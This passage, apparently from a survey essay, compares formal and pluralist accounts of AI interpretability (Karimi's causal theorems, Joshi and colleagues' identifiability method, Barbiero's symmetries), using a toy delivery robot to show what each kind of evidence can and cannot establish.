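where θ is the angle between the change in input that raises the output fastest and the change that raises the concept fastest. Suppose a robot with a camera has a score for the long route that rises by 3 for each unit of an obstacle's size and by 4 for each unit of its brightness, while its concept "blocked" depends only on size. The violation is 1 − 9/25, or 0.64, so much of the score's sensitivity bypasses the concept. A value of 0 would mean that none did. The measure is useful for detecting a bypass, but its size depends on the units, because measuring brightness on another scale would change the 4.

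### Explanation as a causal question

In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that the causal model of a system determines the correct explanation, and that researchers have mostly not tried to find it. Karimi therefore rejects the idea that researchers disagree about explanations because no correct one exists. He divides requests for explanation into six questions, two for each of Pearl's levels.

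| Question | Level | Example with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | Association | Why are 41% of first readings "blocked"? |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | Association | What produces a "blocked" reading? |
| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | Intervention | What happens to the action if someone changes the battery level? |
| How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention | What happens to the action if someone changes the belief? |
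| Why did it make this decision? | Counterfactual | Why did it go short on the delivery where it got stuck? |
| Why would another input have changed the decision? | Counterfactual | Why would it have read again with a high battery? |

Karimi calls an answer "accurate and complete" only if the true structural causal model gives exactly the same answer to that question. The paper then gives two theorems:

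- *Sufficiency.* Anyone with full access to the true model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that the causes form no loops, the model omits no common cause and its background variables are well defined.
- *Necessity.* Any model that differs from the true one, either in an equation or in the probabilities of its background variables, fails to answer at least one of the six questions accurately and completely.

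The sufficiency theorem holds because a structural causal model's equations and probabilities determine the data, the effect of every intervention and the answer to every counterfactual. To meet the theorem's conditions, a model of the robot needs separate variables for each step. Otherwise it would contain a loop, because the robot's action changes its situation, which changes its next action. The model must also include the corridor's state, which affects both sensor readings.

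The necessity theorem also depends on the assumption that any two different models in the class yield different answers to at least one of the six questions. The proof then takes one step. Any model other than the true one yields a different answer to some question, and that answer is wrong under the definition. The theorem therefore follows almost entirely from the definition and the assumption.

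The assumption is also stronger than it looks. Suppose that in one model, the robot's sensor misses a blockage when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.1. Another model reverses the scale throughout, so the sensor misses a blockage when the number is above 0.9. The equations differ, but both models give the same results for every reading, every intervention and every past delivery. They differ only in the value of the random number, which nobody can observe.

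Even if the theorem holds, it applies to the six questions together and not to each one, so a person can explain the robot's choice correctly while having a false model of the building. For example, an engineer who thinks the corridor is blocked with probability 0.2, when the true probability is 0.3, would wrongly expect 34% of first readings to be "blocked". The engineer could still use the robot's six-line rule to explain correctly why it went short and what it would have done with a high battery.

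Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes-optimal classifier, a theoretical limit of prediction that engineers approximate but rarely reach. However, statisticians define prediction error without reference to this classifier and then prove that the classifier minimises it. Karimi defines a correct explanation as one that agrees with the causal model, so the theorems give no independent reason to choose that model as the ideal.

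The stronger, more practical argument for the proposal is that stating causal assumptions exposes mistakes. In Karimi's example, a rejected loan applicant learns that more education would have led to approval. Getting a degree takes years and changes the applicant's age and salary, so the advice may fail even if it correctly describes what the lender's model does when only education changes. The lender's model and the applicant's life have different causal structures, and good advice must account for both.

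The theorems also do not establish whether anyone could read a complete causal model. Many engineers could read the delivery robot's model, which needs only a few equations and about ten numbers. A neural network's weights and operations are already a complete model of its own workings. The Pong policy that Raman and colleagues trained, with two hidden layers of 256 units, has 65,536 weights between those layers alone. A computer can use the network's weights and operations to calculate exactly how any change to the input would affect the action. If access to the true causal model were enough for interpretability, every network with published weights would be interpretable.

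Karimi accepts that even a perfect model of low-level features such as pixels would not help users until someone translated it into concepts they recognise. The proposed remedy is causal abstraction, which groups many small mechanisms into a few larger variables. But Karimi says that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone and that their level of detail should suit the user. The true causal model does not determine which summary a person can read, so transparency remains a separate demand.

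Karimi's paper reports a further objection. People often reason about objects and forces, and ask questions such as what a reasonable person would have done. These questions are hard to express in equations over a fixed list of variables. Karimi suggests adding layers of abstraction but leaves open whether they would be enough.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's levels for a narrower purpose. They do not define a correct explanation. They ask researchers to show that their evidence supports the claim they make. Their examples come from the internals of large language models, but the method applies equally well to policies. It uses three terms from causal inference:

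- An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could calculate it exactly.
- An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.
- An estimand is *identifiable* if every hypothesis in the class gives it the same value, so that the evidence settles the question without having to single out one hypothesis.

For example, someone who only watches the robot's deliveries cannot tell whether the long route on a low battery scores −9 or −20, because both scores lead to the same six-line rule, so the score is not identifiable. Whether the robot ever takes that route on a low battery is identifiable, because it never does under any score that leads to the rule.

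The claim that the robot went short because its battery was low is harder to establish. Suppose the delivery records show that, after a first "blocked" reading, the robot always went short with a low battery and never with a high one. This is an association. In every record the lamp was lit exactly when the battery was low, so at least four rules fit equally well:

| After a first "blocked" reading, go short if | Battery low, lamp off | Battery high, lamp lit |
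|---|---|---|
| the battery is low | go short | read again |
| the lamp is lit | read again | go short |
| both are true | read again | read again |
| either is true | go short | go short |

An intervention does not necessarily show which rule the robot follows. If an engineer charges the battery and the lamp goes out as usual, the robot reads again under all four rules, so the engineer has to control the lamp separately to tell them apart. Each test in the table rules out two of the four rules, and together they leave only one. Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

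Both tests together do not reveal whether the robot runs a tree or a network, because they concern only its actions. They also do not settle claims about chance events on a past delivery. For example, the probability that the poorer sensor would also have read "blocked" when the robot got stuck is known only to be between 78% and 89%, unless the engineer can justify an assumption about how the two sensors' errors are related.

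Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to experiments that change part of a network and observe a change in behaviour. Such an experiment shows that the part can influence the behaviour. Researchers sometimes conclude that they have found the only mechanism, but other parts may be able to produce the behaviour too. When Bush and colleagues altered the plans inside their Sokoban agent, its moves changed, which is good evidence that the plans influence the moves. To claim that the agent cannot play well without those plans, they would need to show that nothing else in the network could take over.

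Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers about model internals to see how common such overstatement is. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how they interpreted common verbs. They note, for example, that "encodes" can imply a counterfactual claim, although some researchers use it more loosely.

The method is the most useful of the three proposals for someone testing a policy, because it shows which experiment to run next. It also applies to claims made under any of the four demands. But it doesn't combine the demands into one, since a claim about 65,536 weights may be fully identifiable and still be impossible to read. The method also doesn't determine which claims are worth testing, and Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks require different degrees of precision. Whether the score is −9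 or −20 doesn't matter to an operator who wants to predict the robot's route in its present building, but it does matter to an engineer who plans to move the robot to a building where the corridor is usually blocked.

### One definition or several

The pluralist view, which opposes all three proposals, is that interpretability depends on who wants to understand a system and why. Lipton lists several reasons for wanting it, including trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will work in new settings, useful information for human decision-makers, and fairness. In Lipton's account, these all involve a mismatch between what training optimises and what matters when people use the model. For example, a firm may want a hiring algorithm to be ethical and legal as well as to find productive staff, but it usually can't optimise ethics or legality directly.

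If people want interpretability because they can't write down everything they care about, no formal test can confirm that a policy meets their needs. The robot could satisfy all four symmetries, and an engineer could have its true causal model, even if its scores ignored the wheelchair user trapped behind the robot. A person who understood the policy might notice the omission, but only by comparing the scores with something outside the model.

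*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) makes the dependence on people explicit by defining an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. By this definition, "with a high battery, the robot would have read again" can be an explanation for the person who charges the robot without being one for the person waiting for the parcel. *GFGE* (2026) adds that people who request an explanation may want a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change or a general pattern.

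Barbiero and colleagues reply that the lack of formal principles has left the field with long lists of desirable properties and much ambiguity. They also point out that three of their four symmetries refer to a particular user, so a definition can be mathematical without giving everyone the same answer. This is a good reply to the claim that dependence on users rules out a formal definition, but it is less convincing about dependence on purposes. An operator and an auditor may know the same words and reason equally well, yet the robot's tree is enough for the operator to predict its next action but not for the auditor to judge its scores. Their later paper allows the premises to vary with the task as well as the user, which brings it closer to the pluralists.

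Barbiero and colleagues reply to the objection that four symmetries may not be enough by saying that researchers can add more. This makes the framework flexible but weakens the hypothesis that four suffice, because researchers could respond to any counterexample by adding a fifth symmetry.

In their later paper, Barbiero and colleagues object that Doshi-Velez and Kim, who tie interpretability to what people can understand, give no formal definition that anyone could test directly. They propose using user studies to guide the choice of premises, then mathematics or measurement to determine whether a model satisfies them. But this assumes that researchers know which premises lead to understanding. In the apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the weights of a simple linear model with two familiar inputs made people worse at correcting its large mistakes, an effect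 that formal checks on the model would not have predicted.

Joshi and colleagues object that the symmetry proposal by Barbiero and colleagues does not explain how breaking a symmetry leads to specific failures in existing methods. The later paper's measurements answer this in part, since they locate a violation, but a reader cannot tell from a violation of 0.64 what will go wrong. Joshi and colleagues also warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers look only where human concepts make looking easy. For example, someone who checks only whether the name "blocked" fits would miss the leakage that lets a robot with a camera treat boxes and people differently. The information-invariance condition could expose this leakage, but only if the check treats "blocked" as a plain yes or no.

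The pluralist view has its own weakness, which is that a false explanation can pass if usefulness is the only standard. Joshi and colleagues raise this objection to a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. They argue that such success supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on those tasks but fail elsewhere. For example, an operator who believes that the robot responds to its battery, when it actually responds to the lamp, will predict every route correctly until the bulb fails.

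The user's purpose therefore affects which question to ask, but not whether the answer is true. Karimi also accepts that how much causal detail an explanation needs depends on the user's objective. The operator can reasonably decide not to ask about the lamp, but this does not make the robot respond to its battery.
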